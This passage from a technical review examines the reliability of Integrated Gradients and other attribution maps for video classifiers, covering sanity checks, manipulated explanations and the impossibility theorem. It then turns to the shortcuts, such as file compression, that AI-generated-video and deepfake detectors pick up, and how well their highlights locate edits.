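However, the way missing frames were filled in may have put Grad-CAM and STAA at a disadvantage. Wijayasingha replaces each missing frame with the nearest earlier frame that remains. If a method gives similar scores to neighbouring frames, its top-ranked frames cluster together and the rest of the clip stays frozen, while a random ranking spreads the top frames over the whole action. This test could therefore penalise maps that are smooth in time, whereas Li and colleagues' test may reward them.

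Wijayasingha's search also has an advantage because it optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. It repeatedly removes the frame whose absence leaves the class probability highest, which takes 135 model runs for a 16-frame clip. The paper also calls for some caution because another of its tables reports the same results for V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer under every method, to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different networks.

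### What the maps revealed about scenery

STEP, not IG, produced the clearest finding about scenery in these studies, the reliance on a basketball backboard described in the first section. Li and colleagues link this reliance on background objects to earlier evidence that networks exploit regularities in a dataset.

The pointing-game results are consistent with this but can't confirm it. Even STEP's highest point missed the person in 43.9% of the maps for R(2+1)D, a network with 97% accuracy. In some of those maps, the highest point may fall on scenery that the network used, while in others the map may be wrong.

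Wijayasingha found a broader reliance on still content. For MC3-18 on UCF101, an average of 1.1 frames out of 16 was enough to keep the predicted class's probability within 10% of its original value. Accuracy was 84% with these frames and 85% with complete clips. The similar accuracy is expected because the search looked for frames that preserved the prediction, but the finding that one frozen frame was usually enough is informative. TimeSformer needed an average of 2.8 frames out of 8 on Something-Something.

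The MC3-18 network recognised only 20% of the clips of people walking on their hands, and often labelled them as handstand push-ups. The frames that were sufficient to produce the wrong label looked like ordinary moments in a push-up, with the arms bent or straight. The network had apparently learned the pose but not the movement that distinguishes the two actions.

V-JEPA 2 made a different mistake on a clip of someone pretending to put an object into a backpack. It predicted that the person was stuffing the object in, and the frames that supported this label came mostly from before the person took the object out again. The probability of the correct label rose from 0.09 to 0.91 with a selection of frames that included the removal. The network could therefore use the frames that showed the removal, but the other frames outweighed them.

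IG can also estimate how much a classifier relies on the surroundings, but other attribution methods can give very different estimates. Trędowicz and colleagues measured the share of positive attribution that fell outside boxes around the hands and objects in Something-Something. It was 33% to 36% for IG, 17% to 19% for MambaLRP, and 11% to 14% for READ. All three methods explained the same predictions on the same clips, so a developer's estimate of how much the network relied on the background might be about three times as high with IG as with READ.

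## What gradient-based attribution cannot establish

More integration steps might narrow the gap between IG's and READ's estimates of how much VideoMamba relies on the background. But even an exact IG map can show the outlines of an image when the network has learned nothing, and it can change when the predicted label doesn't. It also doesn't show how the classifier would respond to an altered clip, and it may include influences that don't affect which class the model predicts.

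### Maps of untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back towards the input. After each stage, they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

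When the weights were randomised, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, while guided backpropagation maps barely changed. In the IG map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new attributions remained high, but with the signs kept, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The weights therefore determined which pixels counted for or against the class, but much of the visible shape came from the photograph. Sarpong and Commey list IG as passing both tests and leave out this difference.

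A linear score, $F(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, shows where the shape comes from. Its gradient is $w_i$ everywhere, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,w_i .$$

With a black baseline, the map is the picture multiplied by the weights. If the weights are random, the map is a speckled copy of the picture, because the average magnitude of the attributions is nine times as large in a region of brightness 0.9 as in a region of brightness 0.1. (The integrated gradients formula in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* has an extra factor of 1/2, which would violate completeness.)

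Convolution can add outlines even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 kernel over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 elsewhere. Inside a uniform area, neighbouring positions have the same on-off pattern, so all pixels get the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient usually changes with it. An untrained kernel can therefore act as an edge detector.

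The input image can also dominate the attribution map when the network is trained but the map explains the wrong class. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows gradient-times-input maps for several logits of a handwritten-digit classifier. The input is a 3, and the 3 is clearly visible in every map, including those for other digits.

### Is the test fair to Integrated Gradients?

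An earlier version of these results, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks produced similar maps. In a note on the paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of IG's inventors, attributed the similarity to the use of absolute values and the many black pixels in the images.

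Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten-digit image are black. With a black baseline, IG assigns these pixels an attribution of 0 in both networks, and the shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly simulated two unrelated lists of positive numbers and found a correlation above 0.8 when half the positions were zero in both. When they compared IG maps on only the non-black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying one image by two unrelated random lists gave nearly the same correlation, 0.424, so the remaining similarity came from the image. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.

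They also found that the total attribution approached zero as the weights became random. By completeness, the network's score for the digit was therefore approaching its score for the black baseline. A display that stretches every map to full brightness hides this drop. Sundararajan and Taly limited their reply to IG on handwritten digits and agreed that visualisations need more work. They defended the signed attributions, but not overlays that drop the signs and rescale each map.

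One can also leave out the factor $x_i - x'_i$ and use only the average gradient along the path. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) did this with an Inception network in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. The structural similarity between the original map and the map from a partly randomised network was almost half that of ordinary IG, and the maps looked random from the third stage of randomisation onwards. They recommend comparing maps with and without the factor. Without it, the attributions lose completeness, so they measure sensitivity rather than shares of the score.

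Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can decide the result of a sanity check. The digit is the only object in a handwritten-digit image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and similar maps could both be correct. They joined photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. The trained network's maps mainly highlighted the relevant photograph, while a random network's maps highlighted both. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original sanity check, passed this one, as did plain gradients. Yona and Greenfeld didn't test IG, but their result makes failing the original check a weaker reason to reject a method.

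Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would get an excellent score, because its maps would change completely when the weights changed. Noise in gradients raises a method's score for the same reason.

The networks in the test also keep some of what they learned. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the random upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers tend to remain influential. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed a neuron through random weights, and one group's activity is ten times as strong. When the strong group raises the neuron's input, the weak group raises it by at least as much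 only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with their old values, so the map should have stayed similar too.

Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed IG in an occlusion test on 1,000 photographs. However, guided backpropagation did worse than IG on the randomisation test. Occlusion is an imperfect test, partly because it creates unusual images, but the disagreement between the two tests supports Binder and colleagues' advice to treat randomisation as a yes-or-no check.

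*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran a similar test on a newer network, HiT, a vision transformer that produces its own maps. These maps changed greatly once all of HiT's blocks were randomised. IG maps of VideoMamba also passed this check, as the previous section reported, but by Binder and colleagues' argument, passing doesn't show that IG is better than a less noisy method.

When an outline in the attribution map comes from the video frames, it moves with them. With a black baseline, a bright player on a dark court can remain visible in the map of an untrained network, and the highlight will appear to follow the player. A baseline that repeats one frame could mislead viewers even more. Pixels that match the repeated frame get an attribution of 0, so the map marks only places that changed and can look like evidence that the network uses motion, even when its weights are random.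 Developers can check this by running the same clip, with the same baseline and display settings, through a copy of the network with random weights and comparing the two overlays.

### Changing the map without changing the label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to a photograph that would alter its attribution map but not its label. For a map $I(x)$ and a measure $D$ of the difference between two maps, they looked for

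$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big)$$

subject to no pixel value changing by more than $\varepsilon$ and the predicted label staying the same. The search took up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that made the maps differ more. One version lowered the importance of the top-ranked pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third drew the map towards a chosen region.

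Researchers attacked IG maps computed with 100 steps, as well as plain gradients and DeepLIFT, on 512 correctly classified photographs. All three methods could produce very different maps for images that looked the same to a person. In a published IG example, the highlight moved to parts of the picture people would consider irrelevant, although no pixel value had changed by more than 8.

The search held only the label constant, so the classifier's confidence could change. The altered pixels may also have led the network to use different evidence, in which case a faithful map should change. The experiment shows that an explanation of one image may not apply to a nearly identical one, but it doesn't show that either map is wrong.

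Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, also kept the network's output nearly constant while making small changes to an image that pushed its attribution map towards a chosen target picture. They succeeded with several methods, including IG. They traced the problem to the shape of the network's function. In a ReLU network, the score is made of linear pieces joined at kinks, and the gradient can jump across a kink even though the score barely changes.

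IG averages gradients over many of these pieces, which can reduce the jumps but doesn't always remove them. Sarpong and Commey list IG as continuous in the input, but the brightening detector from the second section is a counterexample, because its attributions can jump when two nearly equal frames swap places.

The jump in the gradient matters for video because a score that compares two frames can have its kink exactly where the frames are equal. Nearly still footage lies close to that point, so a little camera noise or compression could switch the highlight on or off. Many current transformers replace ReLUs with smooth functions, whose gradients don't jump but can still change quickly. Recomputing the map on a few re-encoded copies of the clip would show whether the highlight is stable under ordinary changes, but not whether it would withstand a deliberate attack.

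### A shift that the network cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed how images are stored without changing any prediction. They added a constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the first layer's bias to cancel it:

$$w^{\top}(x + m) + (b - w^{\top}m) = w^{\top}x + b .$$

For example, suppose a pixel has brightness 0.8 and the score is $F(x) = x$. If we subtract 1 from every input value, the pixel becomes −0.2, and a second network that computes $x + 1$ to compensate still outputs 0.8. With a baseline of 0, IG gives 0.8 for the first network and −0.2 for the second. With a black baseline, which is 0 for the first network and −1 for the second, IG gives 0.8 for both.

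Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a network trained on handwritten digits. They then added a checkerboard to every image and again used a bias to cancel it. The checkerboard appeared in the IG maps for all the baselines they tested, including uniform black, although it had no effect on any prediction.

The problem disappears if the baseline receives the same shift as the image. Every point on the path then moves by $m$, but the difference between input and baseline stays the same, and so do the gradients in any network that cancels the shift exactly. The example therefore illustrates the risk of specifying the baseline after preprocessing more than a flaw in the integral. Some video software applies this kind of shift by subtracting an average training frame, so the baseline clip should go through the same software as the real clip.

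### Training for stable maps

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, trained networks to resist attacks on their maps. Besides the usual loss $\ell(x)$, which measures prediction error, they penalised the largest attribution change that a small alteration could cause:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x)} \big\lVert \mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x') \big\rVert_1 .$$

Here $N(x)$ contains the slightly altered versions of the image $x$, and $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')$ divides the change in loss from $x$ to $x'$ among the inputs or the neurons of an inner layer. The norm adds up the absolute values of these shares, so it penalizes large attribution changes even when they cancel each other. If the penalty added up signed values instead, completeness would reduce it to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$, and with $\lambda = 1$ the whole expression would become the worst loss among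 the altered images. This is the usual objective for making *predictions* robust, which allows large attribution changes that cancel.

Chen and colleagues trained networks to keep their attributions stable under attack. On four image datasets, including traffic signs and flowers, they report more stable attributions than with training for robust predictions alone. In one photograph of a windflower, an attack on a normally trained network left only 0.1% of the 1,000 pixels with the highest attributions in the top 1,000. With two versions of the new training, 58.8% and 60.1% remained. All the networks still recognised the flower.

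Even in this example, about 40% of the top pixels changed. At the end of training, the penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss, which suggests that the optimisation had not fully succeeded. Using this approach on video would require searching for harmful alterations and computing path gradients throughout training. It also wouldn't stabilise the maps of an already trained network.

Smoothing an existing network takes less work. The developer can replace each ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, which rounds off the kink. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that this made IG's attributions agree better with the effects of small changes to the input. But the attributions then apply to the smoothed network, so the developer needs to check that this network gives nearly the same scores as the original.

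### Equal attributions, different reactions

By completeness, IG accounts for the whole change in score from the baseline to the input. This doesn't determine how the score would react to a smaller change. Take three scores of a single brightness value:

$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x), \qquad G(x) = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad H(x) = 2x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

$F$, $G$ and $H$ all equal 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 2$, so IG attributes 1 to $x$ in every case. Near $x = 2$, however, $F$ is flat, $G$ rises and $H$ falls.

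| Score | IG | Value at 1.5 | Value at 2 | Value at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $G$ | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.2 |
| $H$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 |

For $H$, slightly dimming a pixel with a strong positive highlight would raise the score by half, though a viewer who sees the highlight may expect the score to fall. Sarpong and Commey include this kind of expectation among the common misreadings of attributions. They also warn against treating an attribution as a cause in the world. For example, a scoreboard can raise a classifier's score for "basketball" even though it has nothing to do with why the players are playing.

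An attribution map for a single clip may not show whether a video classifier depends on the direction of time. The brightening detector $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ responds only when the second frame is brighter, while $|x_2 - x_1|$ responds to any change. For the clip (0.2, 0.9) with a black baseline, both detectors have attributions of −0.2 for the first frame and 0.9 for the second, because the second frame is brighter all along the path. Running each detector on the reversed clip takes one forward pass and reveals the difference, since the first score falls from 0.7 to 0 while the second stays at 0.7.

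### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) generalized this kind of example in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Suppose someone sees only an attribution map and has to decide between two claims about the model near the input, such as whether raising a certain value would raise or lower the score. If the attribution method is complete and linear, and the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich family, no decision rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

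With one input, the scores $G$ and $H$ have the same attribution, so a rule that uses only the attribution must answer "raises the score" with the same probability $q$ for both. It is correct with probability $q$ for $G$ and $1-q$ for $H$, so on average over the two it does no better than a coin toss. The argument extends to many pixels when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel. IG then gives each pixel the change in its own function's value, so swapping $G$ for $H$ at one pixel leaves the entire map unchanged.

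The result assumes that the family of models includes functions that can bend near the input without changing the attribution. ReLU networks can do this, but linear models can't. If a viewer knows that the score is linear, dividing each IG attribution by $x_i - x'_i$ gives the exact slope for every pixel that differs from the baseline.

The theorem covers IG and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. It applies to using them to answer questions about local behaviour, find features a model shouldn't rely on, or advise people on what to change to get a different result. It doesn't cover plain gradients in the same way, since they lack completeness. At $x = 2$, the gradients of $F$, $G$ and $H$ are 0, 0.5 and −1. These values distinguish all three, but they apply only to small changes.

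Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a form of faithfulness. This summary omits the family of models and the particular question someone wants to answer. Their broader and more useful response is that many failures occur when people use an attribution method to answer a question it wasn't designed for. IG divides up the difference in the model's output between a clip and a baseline, and it can do that correctly without reliably showing how slightly dimming one pixel would change the output.

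The theorem also describes the worst case, so IG maps of trained networks may still do better than chance on some tasks. In the insertion tests on R(2+1)D, IG's ranking recovered the class score much faster than a random ranking did. This result is compatible with the theorem because it covers only particular networks, datasets and ways of removing information, while the theorem concerns what a map can guarantee for any network.

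A better approach is to choose the question first and test the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. To find out whether a classifier depends on a scoreboard, one can cover or replace the scoreboard in many clips and record the classifier's scores. Reversing the clips or shuffling short segments tests whether it depends on the order of events. The altered clips may be unlike the training data, which can distort the results, but the test at least measures how the model responds to the change.

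It is also possible to compute attributions for a chosen set of changes. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure called infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey write as

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (F(x) - F(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input and $\phi$ is the list of attributions. The measure is low when the attributions correctly predict how much the score falls. The best $\phi$ is a least-squares fit to the observed changes in score. If the only input change is lowering $x$ from 2 to 1.5, this fit gives 0 for $F$, 0.5 for $G$ and −1 for $H$. Each number is the fall in score per unit decrease in $x$, so the fit distinguishes the three functions, which IG could not do.

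For a clip, the chosen changes could shift an object by one frame or freeze part of its movement. A single attribution per pixel may still predict the effects of these changes poorly, because they depend on how pixels vary together. *Sparks of Explainability* describes another approach, EVA, which uses verified perturbation analysis to give formal guarantees. These guarantees apply to a specified set of changes, so the user must still decide which changes matter.

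### A logit can contain more than the reason for the class

The last difficulty comes from the choice of target score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the gradient of a logit can change arbitrarily without any change in the classifier's probabilities. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The softmax becomes

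$$\frac{e^{z_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}},$$

because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels. The gradient of each logit, however, gains the gradient of $g$. By linearity, its IG map gains the IG map of $g$.

Suppose a classifier labels a two-frame clip "brightening" or "dimming" with logits $x_2$ and $x_1$, the brightness of the second and first frames. For the clip (0.2, 0.9), the probability of "brightening" is 0.67. With a black baseline, IG for the "brightening" logit gives 0 to the first frame and 0.9 to the second. Adding $5x_1$ to both logits leaves the probability at 0.67 but changes the attributions to 1.0 and 0.9, so the first frame looks more important. Adding a different multiple of each pixel's value to both logits could give any non-black pixel any attribution, so the map could show an unrelated picture while the probabilities stay the same.

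This doesn't contradict implementation invariance, which applies only when two networks have the same target score, because these networks have the same probabilities but different logits. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly penalize a shared function. A logit map can therefore contain material irrelevant to the decision, though this argument doesn't show how much of it there is in ordinary video classifiers.

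Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why logit gradients often look meaningful despite this freedom. A classifier's logits can define a probability density for each class,

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{Z_c},$$

where $Z_c$ is a constant that makes the density add up to 1. The gradient of $\log p(x \mid c)$ is then the same as the gradient of the logit. On this reading, the logit gradient describes how to make an image more typical of the class, not how to distinguish it from other classes. In their experiments on image classifiers, bringing this implied density closer to the real images made the gradient maps more structured. This supports their explanation for the networks they tested, but it is an observation, whereas the cancellation in the softmax is a proof.

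The difference could be large for actions that share objects. A door and a hand are typical of both "opening a door" and "closing a door", so a map of the "opening" logit may highlight them even if they raise the "closing" logit just as much. The order of the door's positions may be the only evidence that distinguishes the two actions.

Adding the shared function $g$ doesn't change a map of the probability, because the probability stays the same at every point on the path. The IG maps that Li and colleagues tested on action recognition used probabilities, so this objection doesn't apply to them. But probabilities saturate, so IG may need more steps to be accurate.

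Attributing the difference between two logits avoids both problems in many cases. In the two-frame example, IG for the "brightening" logit minus the "dimming" logit gives −0.2 and 0.9, with or without the added $5x_1$. For the door, subtracting the "closing" logit from the "opening" logit removes whatever supports both actions equally. The map then depends on the comparison class, so the caption should name both classes. For example, subtracting the "playing tennis" logit instead could highlight the door again.

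## Highlights as evidence that a video is AI-generated

A detector of AI-generated video usually chooses between two labels, so the comparison class is clear, and evidence for "AI-generated" is evidence against "real". Mistakes can do more harm than in action recognition, though. If a platform labels a genuine clip as AI-generated, its creator may lose some income and viewers' trust. Weg, Wang and Liu (2025) argue in *Interpretable AI-Generated Video Detection Using Deep Learning and Integrated Gradients* that people can hardly challenge a label without evidence, and they built a detector that supplies IG highlights as that evidence.

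### One detector, from frames to highlight

Weg and colleagues modelled their detector on diffusion transformers, a type of network that generates video. Such a generator starts from noise in a compressed version of the video, cuts it into blocks that span space and time, and gradually removes the noise. The detector works on blocks of the same kind:

1. Three convolutional layers compress each frame. Each layer halves the height and width, so the result has an eighth of the frame's height and width, with 128 channels.
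2. The software cuts the compressed frames into patches of 2 × 8 × 8 positions, and three more convolutional layers turn each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. One patch corresponds to roughly 64 × 64 pixels in two frames of the original clip.
3. A transformer with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, processes all the vectors and outputs "AI-generated" or "real".

The detector learns its own compression, so its patches may not line up with the blocks a generator used, especially if someone has resized the video.

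Weg and colleagues took their data from GenVideo, a large public dataset. They drew 10,000 real clips, all from a collection called Youku, and 10,000 clips made by several generators, including VideoCrafter, SVD and Pika. They trained the detector on 80% of the clips and tested it on the rest. In its best training round, the detector classified 85% of the test clips correctly, but this figure is slightly optimistic because they chose the round by its test score. It caught 86.7% of the generated clips and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the real ones.

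Suppose a platform ran this detector on 1,000 clips, of which 100 were AI-generated, and the error rates stayed the same. It would flag about 87 generated clips and 149 genuine ones, and IG would produce a highlight for each. About 63% of the flagged clips would therefore be genuine.

The highlights are computed against a baseline of black frames, which leaves black areas unmarked. Weg and colleagues chose IG because it satisfies sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness. These axioms govern how IG divides the classifier's score, and IG can satisfy them even when that score depends on the wrong thing.

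The paper supports its claim of interpretability with one frame from a correctly classified AI-generated clip, shown beside its IG map. Its conclusion adds that the detector can identify hybrid videos (real footage with AI-generated elements) and that IG responds strongly to the synthetic regions, but the paper gives no examples or measurements for this. It also has no insertion or deletion test, no measure of how well the maps locate generated regions, and no comparison with a control map. The paper shows that IG can produce a highlight for this detector, but not that the highlight marks what the detector used.

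### When all the real clips come from one place

Because every real clip came from Youku, the detector could have learned to recognise Youku footage instead of AI-generated footage. Weg and colleagues didn't test for this, so it is an inference from the choice of data. Clips from one collection may share a compression setting, picture size or editing style. The detector's 85% accuracy suggests that it didn't find a perfect cue of this kind, but a weak one could still account for part of its success.

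Even if the map looks plausible, the detector could be responding to compression traces. Compression leaves traces on faces as well as on walls, so if the detector responded to them, the map might mark a face, and a viewer would probably conclude that the face looked synthetic.

Testing the detector on other real footage would be more informative. According to *Physics-Driven Spatiotemporal Modeling for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2025), GenVideo also contains real clips from the MSR-VTT and Kinetics-400 datasets. If the detector flagged far more than 16.5% of those clips, its classifications would depend on where a real video came from.

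Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, tested features from several published detectors on real clips from other collections. They trained a simple linear classifier on each set of features and set its threshold to flag 5% of the real clips in its training benchmark. One classifier, trained on a network's internal features, flagged 100% of the MSR-VTT clips and 60% of the Kinetics-400 clips. Another, trained on the same network's final scores, flagged only 5% and 2% of these clips, but 24% of the real clips from another benchmark, DVF. Every classifier in this comparison flagged at least 15% of the clips in some other real collection. The MSR-VTT clips had an unusually low rate of 3 frames per second and the DVF clips used an older compression format, so some of the errors came from how the clips were processed and not from what they showed.

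Even the structure of a video file can reveal whether the clip is generated. Compressed video stores some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames. Cakiroglu and colleagues classified clips as real or generated using only the number of frames of each type. On four benchmarks, the chance that a random generated clip scored higher than a random real one was between 0.84 and 1.00, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A network that takes decoded frames doesn't receive these counts, but it may detect other traces of the same processing in the pixels.

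Developers have tried to remove such differences. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) describes AIGVDBench, a benchmark that converts every clip to the same compression format, H.264. Frame counts still separated real clips from generated ones with a score of 0.997, because the real clips were longer and the encoder had chosen different frame types for the two classes. *VidGuard-R1* (2025) goes further and standardises bitrate, resolution, frame rate and content across 140,000 videos. The paper describes the resulting dataset as free of shortcuts, but that claim needs the same kind of test.

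### A near-perfect score from file compression

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) examined a detector and its highlights together in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. They studied still images, so their numbers don't transfer directly to video, but the setting resembles a dispute over whether a video is AI-generated. Online marketplaces approve refunds based on customers' photographs, and a customer whose photograph is rejected may appeal.

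The dataset contained 169,751 real review photographs and 16,776 generated ones. The strongest detector scored 0.9999 on a measure that combines precision, the share of flagged images that are fake, with recall, the share of fakes it flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.09 on this test. No product appeared in both the training and test data, so the detector couldn't have succeeded by remembering products.

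The real photographs, however, were WebP files, and the generated ones were JPEGs. When Kuturin and colleagues converted the generated test images to WebP, the near-perfect score fell to 0.7254. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 under the same conversion. Those detectors were already weak, but the small changes suggest that the conversion hadn't simply destroyed all signs of generation. Much of the original score had come from recognising the file format.

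To fix this, the team first converted only the generated images to WebP and retrained the detector. The retrained detector scored 0.9976 on converted images but caught only 24.7% of generated images in their original format. In a small manual check, it labelled every file that had passed through the team's converter as fake, including real photographs, because it had learned to recognise the converter.

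They then gave both classes the same final conversion, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Over three training runs, the average score on original files rose from 0.680 to 0.892. But when they saved each of 3,000 images in eight different ways, 33.0% crossed the detector's threshold in at least one version, so for those images, the way the file was saved could change the verdict.

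Kuturin and colleagues conclude that when a detector relies on a shortcut, any attribution is "a faithful map of the wrong cause". An IG map of their original detector could have passed a deletion test by highlighting compression traces, but it would not have been evidence that the image was AI-generated.

### Do the maps beat controls that ignore the detector?

Kuturin and colleagues accept a map as a possible explanation only if removing what it highlights lowers the detector's score more than removing what a control map highlights. They compared the two drops in score for each image, averaged the differences, and required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above zero. Their control maps were random noise, a central blob and an outline of the image's edges.

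Kuturin and colleagues applied this rule to two detectors. For the detector from the first repair, no map beat the random control on edited images. That detector had called 96 of 100 edited images real, so its score was low almost regardless of what the test removed. On fully generated images, two of 13 maps beat the control, neither of them IG, and Kuturin and colleagues consider this about what chance would produce over all their comparisons.

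On the better detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random control on 200 edited images, and eight did on 60 generated images. The 17 include the blob and the edge outline, which aren't attribution methods. Of the 15 attribution methods, 12 beat the control on edited images. IG did so on both sets. The table shows some of the results for this detector. Its last two columns compare the maps with the regions that editing software was instructed to change. Pixel precision measures how well a map ranks edited pixels above the others.

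| Map | Advantage over random, edited images | Advantage over random, generated images | Pixel precision | Pointing game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | 0.170 | 7.5 |
| Central blob | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 | 56.0 |
| Edge outline | 0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 | 65.0 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.164 | 8.0 |
| IG | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.180 | 17.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 | 0.069 | 0.197 | 30.0 |
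| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 | 60.5 |

IG's confidence intervals were 0.088 to 0.158 on edited images and 0.048 to 0.092 on generated ones, so its map contained information about the detector. However, the map was hardly better than random noise at locating the edits, and a moderator who looked for the edit under its brightest part would usually look in the wrong place. The central blob located edits well because they tended to be near the centre, but it contained no information about the detector.

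Some of the poor overlap may be due to the detector or the labels. The detector flagged only 75 of the 200 edited images, so most of the maps explained a "real" verdict. Editing software also changed pixels outside the requested region. For one generator, the median share of changed pixels outside that region was 34.5%.

The test may have favoured IG because it removed regions by blurring them, and Kuturin and colleagues computed IG with 32 steps from a blurred baseline. They acknowledge a similar advantage for occlusion. On the detector from the first repair, replacing regions with the average colour instead of a blur reversed the sign of the advantage for a whole family of region-based maps, although none of those results was statistically clear. They didn't repeat this check on the better detector.

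The rule for the deletion test only requires a map to beat random noise. On edited images, the blob and the outline both scored slightly higher on average than random noise, but neither difference was significant. Comparing IG directly with the blob would have been a stricter test.

IG did worse on other measurements. In a separate run on 184 images, its infidelity (the error in predicting how the score responds to changes) was 3.31, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for the controls. Adding a little noise to the image also almost completely changed the ranking of pixels in the maps from IG and two other gradient-based methods. Kuturin and colleagues would show moderators a region-based map, which they describe as a way to locate edits, not as an explanation.

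### Tests on manipulated faces

Research on deepfakes, in which software replaces or alters a person's face, includes a few comparisons of attribution methods. Most earlier work judged the methods' maps by eye on a handful of examples, according to both *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024) and *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025). The 2024 paper compared five methods by altering the regions each one highlighted to try to fool the detector, and LIME performed best.

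Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, compared IG with plain gradients, gradient times input and SmoothGrad on a 3D convolutional video detector, using a black baseline for IG. SmoothGrad had the best deletion score by a statistically clear margin, so they used it instead of IG in the rest of the study.

They also devised a test with a known answer. They took a real video and its deepfake version, aligned pixel for pixel, and copied only the eyes, nose or mouth from the fake into the real one. They then measured how much of the map's total, and how many of its 100 highest-ranked pixels, fell inside the altered part.

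This test could check Weg and colleagues' claim about hybrid videos. A detector might respond to the border of the pasted region or to a difference in compression, so the test would also need a control that copies the mouth from one real clip into another. This would show whether pasting alone attracts the highlight.

The known manipulated region is still an imperfect reference for scoring maps. Baldassarre and colleagues note that a detector might rely on a mismatch between a smiling mouth and frowning eyes. If only the mouth is fake, a map that also marks the eyes loses points even though the detector used them. The researchers accept this because someone who asks why a video is fake expects to be shown the manipulation.

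The maps also depended on the detector. A video transformer separated real from fake clips better than the convolutional network, scoring 0.96 against 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. Its maps also placed more of their total attribution inside the altered parts. Kuturin and colleagues later found a similar dependence for image detectors.

Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025), in *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, used a method that doesn't follow a path from a baseline. It replaces part of the signal $R$ in an inner layer with random noise $\epsilon$:

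$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon .$$

The setting $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 at each position. The method searches for the values that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} + \beta\, I(R;Z),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error, $I(R;Z)$ is the amount of information that gets through the noise, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Positions where information must get through to preserve the prediction appear in the map.

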